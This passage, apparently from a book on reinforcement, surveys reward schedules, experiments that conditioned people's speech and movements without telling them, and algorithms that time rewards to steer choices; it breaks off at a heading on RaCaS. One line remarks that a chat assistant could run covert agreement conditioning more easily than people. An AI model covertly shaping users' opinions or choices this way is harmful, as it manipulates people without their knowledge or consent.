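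Two birds whose requirements had been raised gradually over a long period eventually worked for one reward per 875 pecks. One usually did so with hardly a pause, while the other sometimes stopped for as long as six hours. A drop in performance does not always mean that the trainer has asked for too much. When the average requirement on a variable-ratio schedule rose from 110 to 173 pecks per reward, one bird slowed sharply, but after 12 sessions at the new level it was pecking three times as fast as on the first day.

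Ferster and Skinner also describe an adjusting schedule, in which the animal's latest performance determines what it must do for the next reward, so the experimenter doesn't have to judge when to raise the requirement. A reward-setting algorithm can adjust requirements for people in the same way.

Researchers sometimes raise the requirement quickly to find out where an animal gives up. In *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule*, Ihara, Shikano and colleagues (2024) had mice press a lever 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and then 12 times for successive food pellets. The requirement for pellet number R was 5 × e^(0.2R) − 5, rounded to a whole number. One mouse earned 17 pellets in an hour, and by this formula the last one required 145 presses. The largest requirement an animal completes is its breakpoint, a common measure of motivation, but it misses some changes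 in behavior. A low dose of methamphetamine made the mice check the food tray more often without changing their breakpoint.

How far a trainer can thin out rewards also depends on the type of reward. In the experiments of *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation of conditioned approach behavior*, mice worked for either a food pellet or direct stimulation of brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning. As the requirement rose over the sessions, mice working for food pressed faster, while those working for stimulation pressed more slowly.

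Ferster and Skinner discovered by accident that smaller rewards can undo training. A partly blocked food dispenser gave only a few grains per reward. One bird, on a ratio of 40 responses per reward, slowed so much that it earned only eight more rewards in 13 hours.

### Why intermittent reward makes an act last

An act that was rewarded only sometimes usually persists longer after the rewards stop than one that was always rewarded. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, reports that it occurs in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

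Behavior that has been rewarded only some of the time tends to persist longer after rewards stop, partly because the learner has already experienced long runs without a reward. Suppose each act has a 0.1 probability of being rewarded, independently of the others. The chance that 30 acts in a row go unrewarded is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a learner who has earned 100 rewards will have experienced about four runs at least that long, each ending in a reward. When rewards stop for good, the first 30 unrewarded acts look like another such run, but a learner who has been rewarded for every act will find even one unrewarded act unfamiliar.

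The table shows the smallest number of unrewarded acts in a row that would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring under the old schedule.

| Chance that an act pays | Unpaid acts needed | Rewards the learner would have expected in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 299 | 3.0 |

Except under constant reward, the learner persists until it has missed about three expected rewards, however many acts that takes. This fits an explanation described in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, that persistence depends on the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive.

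The probability that rewards have stopped depends partly on how likely a stop seemed beforehand, so a 4% chance of a run of 30 unrewarded acts does not mean a 96% chance that rewards have stopped. If the learner thought there was a 1% chance that rewards had just ended, the 30 unrewarded acts raise it only to about 19%. A learner who trusts the source of the rewards has good reason to continue even longer.

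Learners take longer to detect that rewards have stopped when the rewards were unpredictable, even if the average reward was the same. On a fixed ratio of ten, where every tenth act is rewarded, a learner who could count would know that something had changed as soon as the tenth act went unrewarded. Pigeons evidently don't reason this precisely. After 360 rewards on a fixed ratio of 60, one of Ferster and Skinner's birds pecked over 500 times without reward before its first short break.

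*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on teaching methods for autism, describes two other explanations that rely less on estimating odds. According to frustration theory, an animal on intermittent reward learns to keep responding while it is frustrated. According to sequential theory, it learns that a series of unrewarded acts tends to end in a reward, so the memory of failure becomes a cue to try again. All these accounts predict the basic effect, so observing it doesn't show which is right. The effect may not require emotion, since *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a simulated learner that shows it by tracking the time since its last reward.

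Animals may also lose interest in constant reward while it is still available. *A biologically plausible embodied model of action discovery* compares two animal experiments from the same laboratory. When every response was rewarded, responding peaked on the first day and then fell rapidly. On a variable-interval schedule, it peaked later and declined more gradually.

Ferster and Skinner's own records don't support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that variable-ratio schedules produce the most persistent behavior. Ferster and Skinner describe extinction after variable ratios as "fairly rapid" compared with extinction after variable intervals. One bird trained on a variable ratio made about 5,000 pecks at its old rate and then stopped abruptly. Another, trained on a variable interval, made 18,000 pecks at a slowly falling rate. The birds had different histories, so this does not prove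 that variable intervals produce more persistence, but it is a good reason not to treat the popular ranking as settled.

### The matching law

An animal outside the laboratory usually has more than one thing it could be doing. Richard Herrnstein, who had worked with Ferster and Skinner on their pigeons, gave his own birds two disks to peck, each on its own variable-interval schedule. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement* (1961), he reported that the share of pecks on each disk roughly equaled the share of rewards it supplied. This is the matching law:

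B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses to the two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards obtained from them. If the left disk yields 45 rewards an hour and the right disk 15, the left supplies 75% of the rewards. The law predicts that a bird making 4,000 pecks will make 3,000 of them on the left.

The law is of little use in predicting how an animal will choose between two ratio schedules. If the left disk gives a reward for one peck in 10 and the right for one in 20, the equation holds only when the bird pecks just one disk. Later experiments with interval schedules also showed that animals often divide their responses somewhat more evenly than the rewards are divided.

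Herrnstein later extended the idea to a single activity:

B = kR / (R + Rₑ)

Here k is the highest possible rate of responding, R is the rate of reward for the activity, and Rₑ is the rate of reward from everything else the animal could do. If R is 60 an hour and Rₑ is 20, the animal responds at 75% of its maximum rate. If Rₑ rises to 180, it responds at only 25%, although the activity is rewarded as often as before. This helps explain why the Brelands' hens performed better in a cage. A trainer can therefore strengthen a behavior by removing the alternatives, without rewarding it more.

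### Instructions and self-made rules

According to Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*, a textbook illustration, both people and pigeons respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. Designers rely on such patterns, as in *BEP-IM*, an incentive scheme for people whose vehicles collect sensor data. In experiments, however, adults often behave quite differently from pigeons.

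On a fixed interval, many adults either respond steadily throughout or wait and respond once or twice near the end. Lowe, Beasty and Bentall (1983), in *The Role of Verbal Behavior in Human Learning*, rewarded two infants under a year old with food or music for touching a cylinder, and both paused and then sped up, much as pigeons do. One explanation for the difference is that adults tell themselves a rule, such as "wait half a minute, then press", and follow it. But the study had only two infants, and adults in these experiments usually work for points or small change, which may matter less to them than grain does to a hungry bird.

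Experiments that vary the instructions provide better evidence. Kaufman, Baron and Kopp (1966), in *Some Effects of Instructions on Human Operant Behavior*, put people on the same variable-interval schedule but told them different things about it. The instructions influenced them more than the schedule did. Those who believed that payment depended on the number of responses worked faster than those who believed it depended on time.

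In *Uninstructed Human Responding* (1977), Matthews, Shimoff, Catania and Sagvolden repeated the linked-box experiment with college students. They shaped some students to press a key without mentioning it. Like pigeons, these students pressed faster on a variable-ratio schedule than their partners did on the linked interval schedule. When an experimenter demonstrated the key press instead, the difference was no longer reliable.

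People do give up a false rule if they lose enough by following it. In Mark Galizio's *Contingency-Shaped and Rule-Governed Behavior* (1979), participants turned a handle to avoid losing money. They kept following inaccurate instructions while these did no harm, but stopped once the instructions led to losses. People can therefore hold a wrong belief about a schedule for a long time if nothing happens to expose it.

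Someone trying to influence adults can change their behavior at once by stating a rule, without shaping. But adults may settle on a mistaken theory and fail to respond to the real contingency, unless there seems to be nothing to work out, as in the psychologist William Verplanck's experiments on conversation.

### Are variable rewards the most addictive?

Skinner wrote that the contingencies of gambling devices are "notorious for their ability to command sustained behavior". People now often make a stronger claim about apps, that variable rewards are the most addictive kind. Besides frequent or persistent behavior, addiction involves harm and difficulty in stopping despite that harm, and a pigeon's pecking rate doesn't measure either of these.

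A slot machine is a simple variable-ratio schedule in which each play has the same chance of winning whatever happened before, so the arithmetic of dry spells applies to it directly. Lewis and Duncan (1956), in *Effect of Different Percentages of Money Reward on Extinction of a Lever-Pulling Response*, had students play a slot machine that eventually stopped paying. The smaller the share of pulls that had paid, the longer the students kept playing. This is good evidence that intermittent reward makes people persist, at least for the length of an experiment.

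The connection with problem gambling is less certain. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, a study of slot-machine play, cites an experiment in which frequent gamblers took longer than recreational gamblers to stop responding after intermittent reward. Long exposure to gambling might have made the frequent gamblers more persistent, but people who are already slow to stop might also be more likely to become frequent gamblers. The researchers who ran that experiment considered the evidence for the role of intermittent reward in gambling sparse.

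Extinction experiments also differ from a casino in that they measure how long people play after all payment has stopped, whereas a real machine keeps paying out, but less than it takes in. A gambler may know this and keep playing, and a failure to notice that the rewards have stopped can't explain that behavior.

Near misses are another feature of gambling machines that could keep people playing. In Kassinove and Schare's *Effects of the "Near Miss" and the "Big Win" on Persistence at Slot Machine Gambling* (2001), students played a simulated machine on which 15%, 30% or 45% of plays narrowly missed a win. The 30% group kept playing longest after the wins stopped, while an early big win made no clear difference. Near misses can have a different effect in other circumstances. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a study in which rats that experienced near misses during extinction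 were slower to resume the act when it was rewarded again.

An experiment could show that variability itself is addictive only if it compared predictable and unpredictable payouts in games with the same speed, stakes and average return, and followed the players long enough to see who came to harm. The laboratory studies described here did not do this. Clark and Zack's review *Engineered Highs* (2023) proposes that behavioral addiction may require rewards that are both variable and frequent. Surveys give this idea some support. They generally link gambling problems more closely to slot machines, on which a person can play hundreds of times an hour, than to lotteries, which pay out at least as unpredictably.

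## Experiments that conditioned people without telling them

Adults in experiments often follow rules they make up themselves, so it is hard to tell what the rewards alone would have done. In the 1950s several psychologists tried to avoid this problem by misleading people about what was happening or telling them nothing. While the participants thought they were taking a vocabulary test, playing for points or chatting with a roommate, an experimenter rewarded one kind of word or movement and counted how often it occurred.

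The main dispute about these experiments is whether people must consciously work out what earns a reward before the reward can change what they do.

### A murmur after plural nouns

In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds*, Greenspoon (1955) asked people to say words in no particular order. Those who heard "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun said significantly more plural nouns than a control group without the sound. A disapproving "huh-uh" decreased the use of plural nouns but increased the use of other words.

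To check for awareness, Greenspoon briefly interviewed each participant afterward and excluded anyone who had connected the murmur with plural nouns. A short interview can easily miss awareness. People also counted as unaware if they had a wrong theory that still led them to give the rewarded answers. For example, a participant might say "apples, pears, plums", hear approval, and decide that the experimenter wants more fruit. People tend to list fruit in the plural, so this participant will say more plural nouns without knowing the real rule. Psychologists call such a theory a correlated hypothesis.

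*Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* describes how psychology students at Harvard repeated the experiment on fellow students. They presented it as a study of vocabulary and asked each participant for 800 words. During 300 of these, they rewarded plural nouns by saying "mmm-hmm" or "good" or by visibly writing the word down. The rate of plural nouns rose in 13 of the 14 participants, with a median increase of 95%. Unlike Greenspoon's participants, 12 of the 14 noticed the reward. Six of them correctly named the kind of word that earned it, two named a narrower or related kind, and four could not say.

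In a second experiment, the students rewarded words related to travel or to living things. Fourteen of the 16 participants used the rewarded kind more often, while use of the other kind did not change significantly, so the participants were not just warming up. Thirteen people mentioned the reward. Ten of them could not correctly say what earned it, though five of those ten came close. One participant explained, "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them." That person had worked out most of what earned the reward and was cooperating on purpose.

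The murmur therefore changes what people say, but these experiments provide little evidence that it does so without their noticing. The best evidence comes from the few participants whose speech changed and who could report neither the reward nor the kind of word they were saying more often.

### Points for a pencil tap

When William Verplanck's introductory psychology class at Harvard tried Greenspoon's procedure, most of the students failed with every participant. Those who succeeded seemed to him the best-looking and most mature, with the most prestige among their classmates. He concluded that a murmur works only on someone who cares how the experimenter reacts.

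Verplanck's solution, described in *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* (1956), was to make people respond to each reward, a point, by writing it down immediately. The experimenter tells the participant to work for points, without saying what earns them, and explains that each tap of the experimenter's pencil on the table means one point. The experimenter answers no questions and avoids smiling or nodding.

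Suppose the target is to take the top off a fountain pen and put it back on. The experimenter taps for the first movement of any kind, which usually starts the person moving about. The experimenter then taps for movements of the right hand, then for moving toward the pen, touching it, lifting it and taking the top off. By the end, the person earns a point only for the whole act. Verplanck reported that shaping usually took no more than 10 minutes, though it could take 25. One person learned to raise their left forearm in two minutes, after 9 taps, and another learned in five minutes, after 17.

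About a third of Verplanck's students failed with their first participant. They made the same mistakes as novice animal trainers, such as holding back the reward too long, staying too long on one step or tapping late. Movements they had rewarded by accident tended to reappear when the points stopped. Students who had already trained rats or pigeons learned the technique faster.

Once people had learned an act, the students could reward it less often or train them to do it only in response to a cue. For example, one participant earned points for rubbing his nose when the experimenter's cigarette was in the ashtray, but not when it was in the experimenter's mouth. Verplanck found the records hard to distinguish from those of rats, except that people learned faster. When the points stopped altogether, many participants grew bored or rude. One gave the experimenter another minute to award a point,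 then left after three minutes without one.

#### Steering a conversation

The same method worked on speech. When students tapped for every sentence that named an author or a book, they got a long discussion of literary figures. When they tapped only for sentences about one author, the discussion narrowed to that author.

In another version, participants earned points whenever they mentioned their immediate family. One person talked about family more and more, then burst out, "You've got me talking about my family, and it's none of your business." The participant sat silent for a while, then talked about other things. Verplanck later learned that this person had been worried about an alcoholic brother.

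The outburst is a clear case of counter-control. The participant noticed a change in their own conversation and blamed the experimenter for it, and that was enough to end the training. The painful topic probably mattered too. If the taps had followed the names of trees, the same person might have noticed just as much and not minded.

#### How much the participants knew

Verplanck defined awareness as being able to state one or more of the rules the experimenter was following. By this definition, about half of the people trained to make a movement did not know which movement earned points until long after they were making it steadily. Some of the others announced a sudden insight, but this seldom changed what they did. One participant who knew the theory said, "Oh, now you're extinguishing me", and kept responding in case the points came back.

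Telling people the rules had a larger effect. With full instructions, participants immediately behaved the way the others did only after many rewards. Many people still learned the behavior without knowing the rules.

Even people who had just conditioned someone else could fail to notice that they were being conditioned. Verplanck assigned half of each class to reward speech and the other half to reward movement, then had the two halves condition each other. Many students who had been rewarding words did not realize that they were now earning points for a movement. But when an experimenter announced a demonstration of conditioning, most participants became self-conscious and would not work.

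The paper is good evidence that shaping works on willing adults who do not know the target behavior. It is weaker evidence of how many stayed unaware, because "about half" is a summary of class exercises, not a count made with a fixed test. The participants knew that they were working for points and that somebody was deciding when to award them, but they were not told the rule.

### Agreement in ordinary conversation

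Verplanck's *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955) went further and concealed the whole experiment. Seventeen students held conversations of at least half an hour with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who thought they were simply talking. Two took place in restaurants and one over the telephone, and the topics included vacations, Marxism and Liberace.

With 17 of the 24 people, the student only counted statements for the first ten minutes, disguising the tally as doodles. For the next ten minutes, the student rewarded every opinion (a statement that began with "I think", "I believe" or a similar phrase) by agreeing with it or paraphrasing it. In the last ten minutes, the student disagreed with each opinion or did not respond. The median share of statements that were opinions rose from 32% to 56%, then fell back to 33%.

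The other seven people got agreement first, then silence, then agreement again. Their median shares of opinions were 57%, 30% and 60%, so the length of the conversation alone does not explain the change. All 24 people gave a larger share of opinions when the student rewarded them, although they did not talk more overall. Repeating people's words had less predictable effects than agreeing. It barely changed one person's share of opinions but multiplied another's by 11.

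Nobody showed any sign of knowing about the experiment. One woman's partner asked what she was doodling and was satisfied when she showed him. Some people got angry when their partner turned disagreeable, and seven left or fell silent before the last ten minutes were over. Verplanck later described the experiment to an acquaintance, who promptly tried it on him and succeeded without his noticing.

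The study measured how often people gave opinions, not which opinions they held. Other experimenters tried to influence which opinions people expressed, with mixed results. Hildum and Brown (1956), for example, found that saying "good" led people to express more favorable attitudes toward an educational philosophy, while "mm-hmm" had no effect.

#### Failed repeats

All 24 people moved in the predicted direction. If the opinions had varied by chance, the probability of that would have been about one in 17 million, which rules out luck. But the count could have been biased, because the students who counted the opinions knew what result Verplanck expected and only one of them used a tape recorder. Verplanck considered whether his students had made up their data and rejected the idea "without hesitation".

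*The control of the content of conversation through reinforcement* (1961) gives reason to be cautious about the study. Azrin, Holz, Ulrich and Goldiamond repeated it with 19 student experimenters, but only two managed to follow the procedure, and there was evidence that some of the others had made up part or all of their data. Four experienced experimenters then tried, and none could complete the experiment. When these four did not react to what their partners said, all 12 partners left within ten minutes.

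Ulrich tried again in 1962 with 151 students. About one in five followed the procedure to the end, and their data showed no significant effect of giving or withdrawing rewards.

Given these repeats, Verplanck's figures are weak evidence that agreement leads people to state more opinions. Most of the repeats failed before they could test the effect, so they do not prove that there is none. It is very hard for a person to hold a natural conversation while classifying every sentence and responding on cue, though it would be much easier for a chat assistant. People may also differ so much in how they talk that a few minutes of agreement make little difference.

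### A movement too small to see

In the thumb-twitch experiment by Hefferline and colleagues, the three uninformed volunteers who learned to switch off a hum did so with a movement too small to see. They had far fewer chances to guess what the experimenter wanted than people do when an experiment conditions their speech.

The experiment also had three comparison groups, which ABAI, the Association for Behavior Analysis International, describes:

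- One group knew that some response, which the experimenters did not name, would stop the noise.
- Another group knew that the response was a tiny twitch of the thumb.
- The last group knew this too, and could watch a display that registered each twitch.

All four groups performed similarly, according to ABAI, but the experiment was too small to support its conclusion that awareness added nothing to the effect of the contingency. Only 12 volunteers across the four groups produced usable records, so the comparison could have missed quite a large difference.

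The result for the uninformed group is more persuasive because someone with a wrong theory about vocabulary can easily end up saying plural nouns, whereas it is hard to think of a belief about the noise that would lead someone to make one particular tiny twitch. A volunteer could perhaps have made it by tensing the whole hand to try to stop the noise, but the three said they had not thought they could stop it.

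Behavior analysts sometimes cite a more extreme case, Paul Fuller's 1949 report that he had shaped the behavior of a patient in a coma. ABAI is cautious about this case because an unresponsive patient may still have some awareness. Hefferline's volunteers were awake and could answer questions, so it is easier to check that they were unaware of the conditioning.

The experiment had little influence on the wider debate. ABAI counted 174 citations of the 1959 paper and three closely related reports, but only ten of those citations were in work mainly about basic cognitive processes. ABAI blames cognitive psychologists' hostility toward behaviorism. The critics concentrated on experiments with words, where their case was stronger.

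### Did people know more than they said?

Leonard Krasner reviewed 31 studies of rewarded speech in 1958 and found only two with negative results for unaware participants. These results support learning without awareness only to the extent that the researchers had correctly identified who was unaware.

Levin, and later Spielberger and Levin, tested this by interviewing participants more thoroughly than usual. After four questions like those in earlier studies, some people seemed to have learned without awareness. When the researchers asked more specific questions, many of these people turned out to have known what earned the reward. Those who still seemed unaware had learned no more than a control group.

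Greenspoon replied that such probing gradually leads people to the answer. After several pointed questions about plural nouns, someone who had never thought about them might sincerely report having noticed the connection. A short interview can therefore miss awareness, while a long one can create it. Neither shows whether a person who knows the rule at the end already knew it when their behavior began to change.

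Dulany found evidence that a wrong theory could still be useful. Most of the participants he successfully conditioned thought the experimenter's sound meant they should stay on the same topic. They would have counted as unaware in Greenspoon's interview, although they were deliberately following a rule.

#### When words and actions come apart

Verplanck thought the argument about awareness had stopped making progress, and began to treat what people say about a task as a behavior to study in itself. Verplanck's *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962) describes an experiment in which college students sorted picture cards into two piles. Cards showing one object belonged on the right, and those showing more belonged on the left. Before placing each card, the students said aloud the rule they were trying.

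The experimenter said "Right" to students in one group when they put the card in the correct pile, and to students in another when they stated the correct rule, wherever they then put the card. After a student got ten in a row correct, the experimenter began to say "Wrong" after four of every ten correct responses as well as after every incorrect one.

Students rewarded for stating the rule gave some version of it on 94% of the later trials but put only 77% of the cards in the correct pile. So on at least one trial in six, they stated the rule but didn't follow it, because only stating it earned approval. An interviewer who nods at the expected answer could similarly affect what people say about their own behavior.

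Students rewarded for placing the cards showed the opposite gap. They stated a version of the correct rule on 48% of trials but placed 72% of the cards correctly. Luck could explain the difference, because someone following a wrong rule will still put about half the cards in the correct pile. Half of the remaining 52% is 26%, which would bring the total to 74%, slightly more than the students achieved. Verplanck took the gap as further evidence that the rules people state do not fully account for what they do, but the students need not have known more than they could say.

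#### Brewer's verdict

In 1974 William Brewer concluded that there was no convincing evidence for conditioning in adult humans. He thought rewards do affect people's behavior, but through conscious reasoning.

This explains most experiments with words well. Many participants could state the rule or something close to it, some said they were trying to please the experimenter, and those who seemed unaware often no longer did when asked better questions. But it explains the thumb twitches poorly. Brewer's conclusion was therefore too sweeping, though the evidence against it comes only from a few people making a movement that hardly anyone would make on purpose.

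The disagreement matters less to a trainer than to the person being trained. A reward changes behavior whether or not it works through conscious reasoning. But someone who has worked out what is being rewarded can decide to ignore the reward, like the participant who stopped talking about family.

### Cues hidden from sight

More recent experiments instead hide the cue that indicates which action will pay. In a 2008 experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, pressing a key won money after one symbol and lost money after another. The symbols appeared too briefly, and too close in time to other images, for people to see them consciously. People still learned to press for the winning symbol and hold back for the losing one.

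Later studies have not reproduced the result. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with stricter checks on what people could see. The first followed the 2008 design closely. The second replaced money with a primary reward, which people do not have to learn to want, and shortened the delay between the symbol and the outcome. It also hid the symbols differently, by showing them to one eye while the other saw a flashing pattern. In both experiments, the data favored the conclusion that no learning had occurred. Further attempts in 2022 and 2023 also failed to reproduce the original effect. One of these was a registered replication, in which the journal reviews the plan before the results are known.

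Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, compared visible and hidden cues in the same people. The 38 participants saw pairs of unfamiliar symbols and decided each time whether to press a key. A correct decision earned a token and a wrong one lost a token. In one condition the symbols were in plain view. In the other, patches of visual noise shown just before and after each symbol masked it, and the researchers adjusted how long the symbol appeared until the participant could only guess its shape.

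After every trial, participants said whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. If they were right on a masked trial and had even a hunch, the researchers counted them as aware and discarded that trial. The researchers also excluded 12 people who were aware on more than a quarter of the masked trials and one who didn't seem to be paying attention on the visible trials, which left 25 participants.

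The researchers measured learning with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero when people respond the same way to winning and losing symbols and grows as their responses to the two differ more.

| Condition, 70 learning trials | Average d′ | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible symbols | 2.90 | 2.10 |
| Masked symbols | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Cohen's d is the average divided by the spread between people, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. With masked symbols, the data were about 17 times more likely if nobody had learned than if people had learned as much as the researchers expected. Their original plan specified a smaller expected effect, taken from the 2008 experiment, and using it leads to the same conclusion.

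Participants then had to respond to the symbols they had already learned in plain view, now masked so that they could not see which one was there. Although they knew which symbol paid, their average d′ was −0.26, not reliably different from chance.

*Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) tested whether people can respond to a cue out of habit without consciously seeing it, and found no evidence that they can. Over 400 trials, people learned to take or pass up pictures of ice cream according to the symbol that came with them. The researchers then changed which ice creams were worth points. With visible symbols, people made more mistakes when the new values conflicted with their old habit. They responded at chance when the symbols were masked, and showed no pull toward the habit. The study had 100 participants, 75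 after exclusions.

These careful experiments show that people do not learn from cues they cannot see, but they don't establish that lack of awareness is the reason. Masking a symbol by showing it faintly and briefly between patches of noise unavoidably limits how much information about it gets through, and that alone may make it hard to learn about. Discarding every trial on which a person had a correct hunch makes the problem worse, since those are the trials on which the most information got through.

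### What each experiment hid

The experiments seem to contradict one another mainly because researchers have used "awareness" to mean several different things. Sorting the experiments by what the participants did not know makes them easier to reconcile.

| Experiment | Hidden from participants | Did behavior change? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenspoon's plural nouns | Which words earned approval, and why | Yes, though some people may have had a useful theory |
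| Verplanck's pencil taps | Which act earned points | Yes |
| Verplanck's conversations | That there was an experiment | Yes in his study, but not in later repeats |
| Hefferline's thumb twitches | The movement itself and its effect on the noise | Yes, in very few people |
| Skora's masked symbols | Which symbol was on the screen | No |

Participants in the masked experiments knew they were in an experiment, knew what the reward was and were trying to earn it. They also knew that the symbols mattered, and lacked only a clear view of them. A dog that could not hear the word "Sit" would not learn to obey it either, but that would not show that dogs have to understand their training. So the failure of Pessiglione's result is no evidence against shaping people who can see the cues and the rewards but do not know the rule.

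Everyday software more often uses rewards that people can see, such as a notification badge or a count of likes, which would hardly work if they were hidden. But users may not know which of their actions brings the reward, how the requirement changes, or whether anyone means to change their behavior.

#### Hiding the rule

Experiments with visible cues and a hidden rule have given mixed results. In a 1997 study, Bechara and colleagues had people choose cards from four decks, two of which paid better in the long run. People began to favor those two decks before they seemed able to identify them. But as with the plural-noun experiments, better testing revealed more awareness. When Maia and McClelland (2004) asked more detailed questions during the game, they found that people who were choosing well usually knew which decks were better.

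People may still learn something without being aware of the link between a cue and a reward. Leganes-Fonteneau and colleagues rewarded people for naming the color of a target. Without telling them, they paid on 90% of trials when the target appeared over one shape, such as a square, and on 10% when it appeared over another. Afterward, even participants who had formed no accurate expectation about the shapes attended more to the one that had come with rewards. The experiment changed what drew their attention, but it did not shape a new action.

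The evidence suggests that people can change a simple action without being able to state the link between the action and its consequence. With more complicated behavior, such as choosing words or cards, the people who show the largest changes often have at least a rough idea of what is being rewarded. A rough idea can be enough for the trainer's purposes, even if it is wrong.

#### Hiding the purpose

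It is much easier to keep people from knowing why they are being rewarded than from knowing what earns the reward. In the Harvard vocabulary experiment, six people correctly named the kind of word that earned approval, but nobody said it was an experiment on conditioning. Some thought the experimenter was studying how they thought. The critics' long interviews do not contradict this, because they were designed to find out whether people knew what earned the reward.

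Page (1969) made the same distinction in a critique of experiments on conditioned attitudes. Researchers had tried to give nonsense syllables pleasant or unpleasant associations, then asked participants to rate the syllables. Some participants noticed the contingency, and some of those also guessed what ratings the experimenter was hoping for. Most of the people who guessed chose to cooperate rather than resist. Page concluded that the supposed conditioning was largely their decision to help.

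People who volunteer for an experiment have some reason to be helpful, so we can't infer from their behavior how they would treat a company or a program whose purpose they had guessed. Their beliefs about the purpose seem to matter a great deal. Ekman, Krasner and Ullmann rewarded emotional words with "mm-hmm" and told half of their participants that the sound would follow whatever behavior the researchers were studying. They also told some that the experiment measured personal problems and others that it measured empathy. Among participants who knew what the sound meant, those who thought the experiment measured problems used fewer emotional words, and those who thought it measured empathy used more.

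## Experiments in which algorithms steered people's choices

A program can time rewards more reliably than Verplanck's students could, especially when a person can only press one of two buttons. Researchers have used games this simple to test reward-setting algorithms, which time a person's rewards to steer their choices toward a target.

### A contest to make people prefer one option

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to steer people's choices. Each participant would choose between two options 100 times, trying to earn as many rewards as possible, and would learn after each choice whether it had earned one. The competitors would decide which choices earned rewards, aiming to make participants choose one option, the target, as often as possible.

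Dan and Loewenstein required each competitor to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so competitors could not simply reward the target every time and the other option never. On each trial, a competitor could put a reward on both options, one or neither. A person who chose at random would collect 25 of the 50 rewards on average.

Competitors could control only the timing of rewards. Participants never learned whether the option they passed up would have given a reward, and any reward on it was lost. A competitor could therefore obey the rule and still hide most of the other option's rewards by placing them on trials when the participant was unlikely to choose it.

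Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to organizing a seminar with a different guest lecturer each week. An organizer who knows which guests are more interesting can try to raise attendance over the year just by choosing their dates.

The competition had two tracks. In the static track, competitors submitted a complete list of rewards in advance, and the list stayed the same for every participant assigned to it. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that set the rewards for each trial based on the participant's earlier choices.

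The rules allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ static lists, far too many to try on people. A competitor could search them with a mathematical model that predicts each choice from the choices and rewards before it. Dan and Loewenstein call this choice engineering. The alternative, choice architecture, relies on general psychological principles. For example, a competitor who thinks first impressions matter would put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's rewards at the end.

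### How three rewards can create a preference

Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards, shows why timing can work. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of what each option is worth. After each choice, it updates the estimate for the option it chose:

new Q = Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the choice was rewarded and 0 if not, and a is the learning rate, which sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose both estimates start at 0 and a is 0.2. If the learner's first three choices of the target are all rewarded, the estimate for the target rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. The estimate for the other option stays at 0 because the learner has not tried it.

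A second formula converts the gap between the estimates into a probability of choosing the target:

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × gap))

The number b sets how strongly the learner favors the option with the higher estimate. The table uses b = 3, chosen only for illustration.

| Rewards found on the target | Estimate for the target | Estimate for the other option | Chance of choosing the target next |
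|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0 | 81% |

The last figure depends heavily on b. It would be 62% with b = 1 and 92% with b = 5.

Now suppose the designer places a reward on the other option. The learner has a 19% chance of finding it. If it does, its estimate for that option rises to 0.2 and its chance of choosing the target falls to 70%. If it doesn't, the designer has used up one of that option's 25 rewards without the learner finding out. If the learner kept choosing the target 81% of the time, it would find only about five of those 25 rewards, compared with 12 or 13 if it chose at random.

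The designer can't stop rewarding the target after this good start, because one unrewarded choice lowers the estimate for the target to 0.39 and the chance of choosing it again to 76%. The designer has to save some of the target's rewards for when the preference weakens.

Dan and Loewenstein used simulations with a Q-learner to measure how much a good reward schedule could increase choices of a target option. The learner chose the target 55% of the time when the target's rewards came first and the other option's came last. It chose the target 64% of the time under a static schedule designed with the Q-learning model, and 70% under an adaptive program designed with the same model.

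### The competition and its disputed winner

The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person faced one entry and received 40 cents, plus one cent for every reward. As results came in, the organizers sent more participants to the entries that were doing best, to rank the leaders more reliably.

Published accounts disagree about which approach won the competition. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that choice engineering was the most successful method. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), an adaptive program based on a psychological principle, beat every other entry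 in either track. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem had entered RaCaS themselves.

The two conclusions probably differ because they concern different tracks. An earlier paper by the organizers, from 2023, covered only the static track. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem's best static entry led people to choose the target about 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the result of that track's winner. They based the entry on rules of thumb, such as that people rarely switch right after a reward. So even among static schedules, the competition gives little reason to think that a mathematical model is much better than good intuition.

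RaCaS did between two and eight percentage points better than the best static schedule. But it could respond to each participant, so its advantage doesn't show that psychological principles are better than mathematical models.

#### How RaCaS worked

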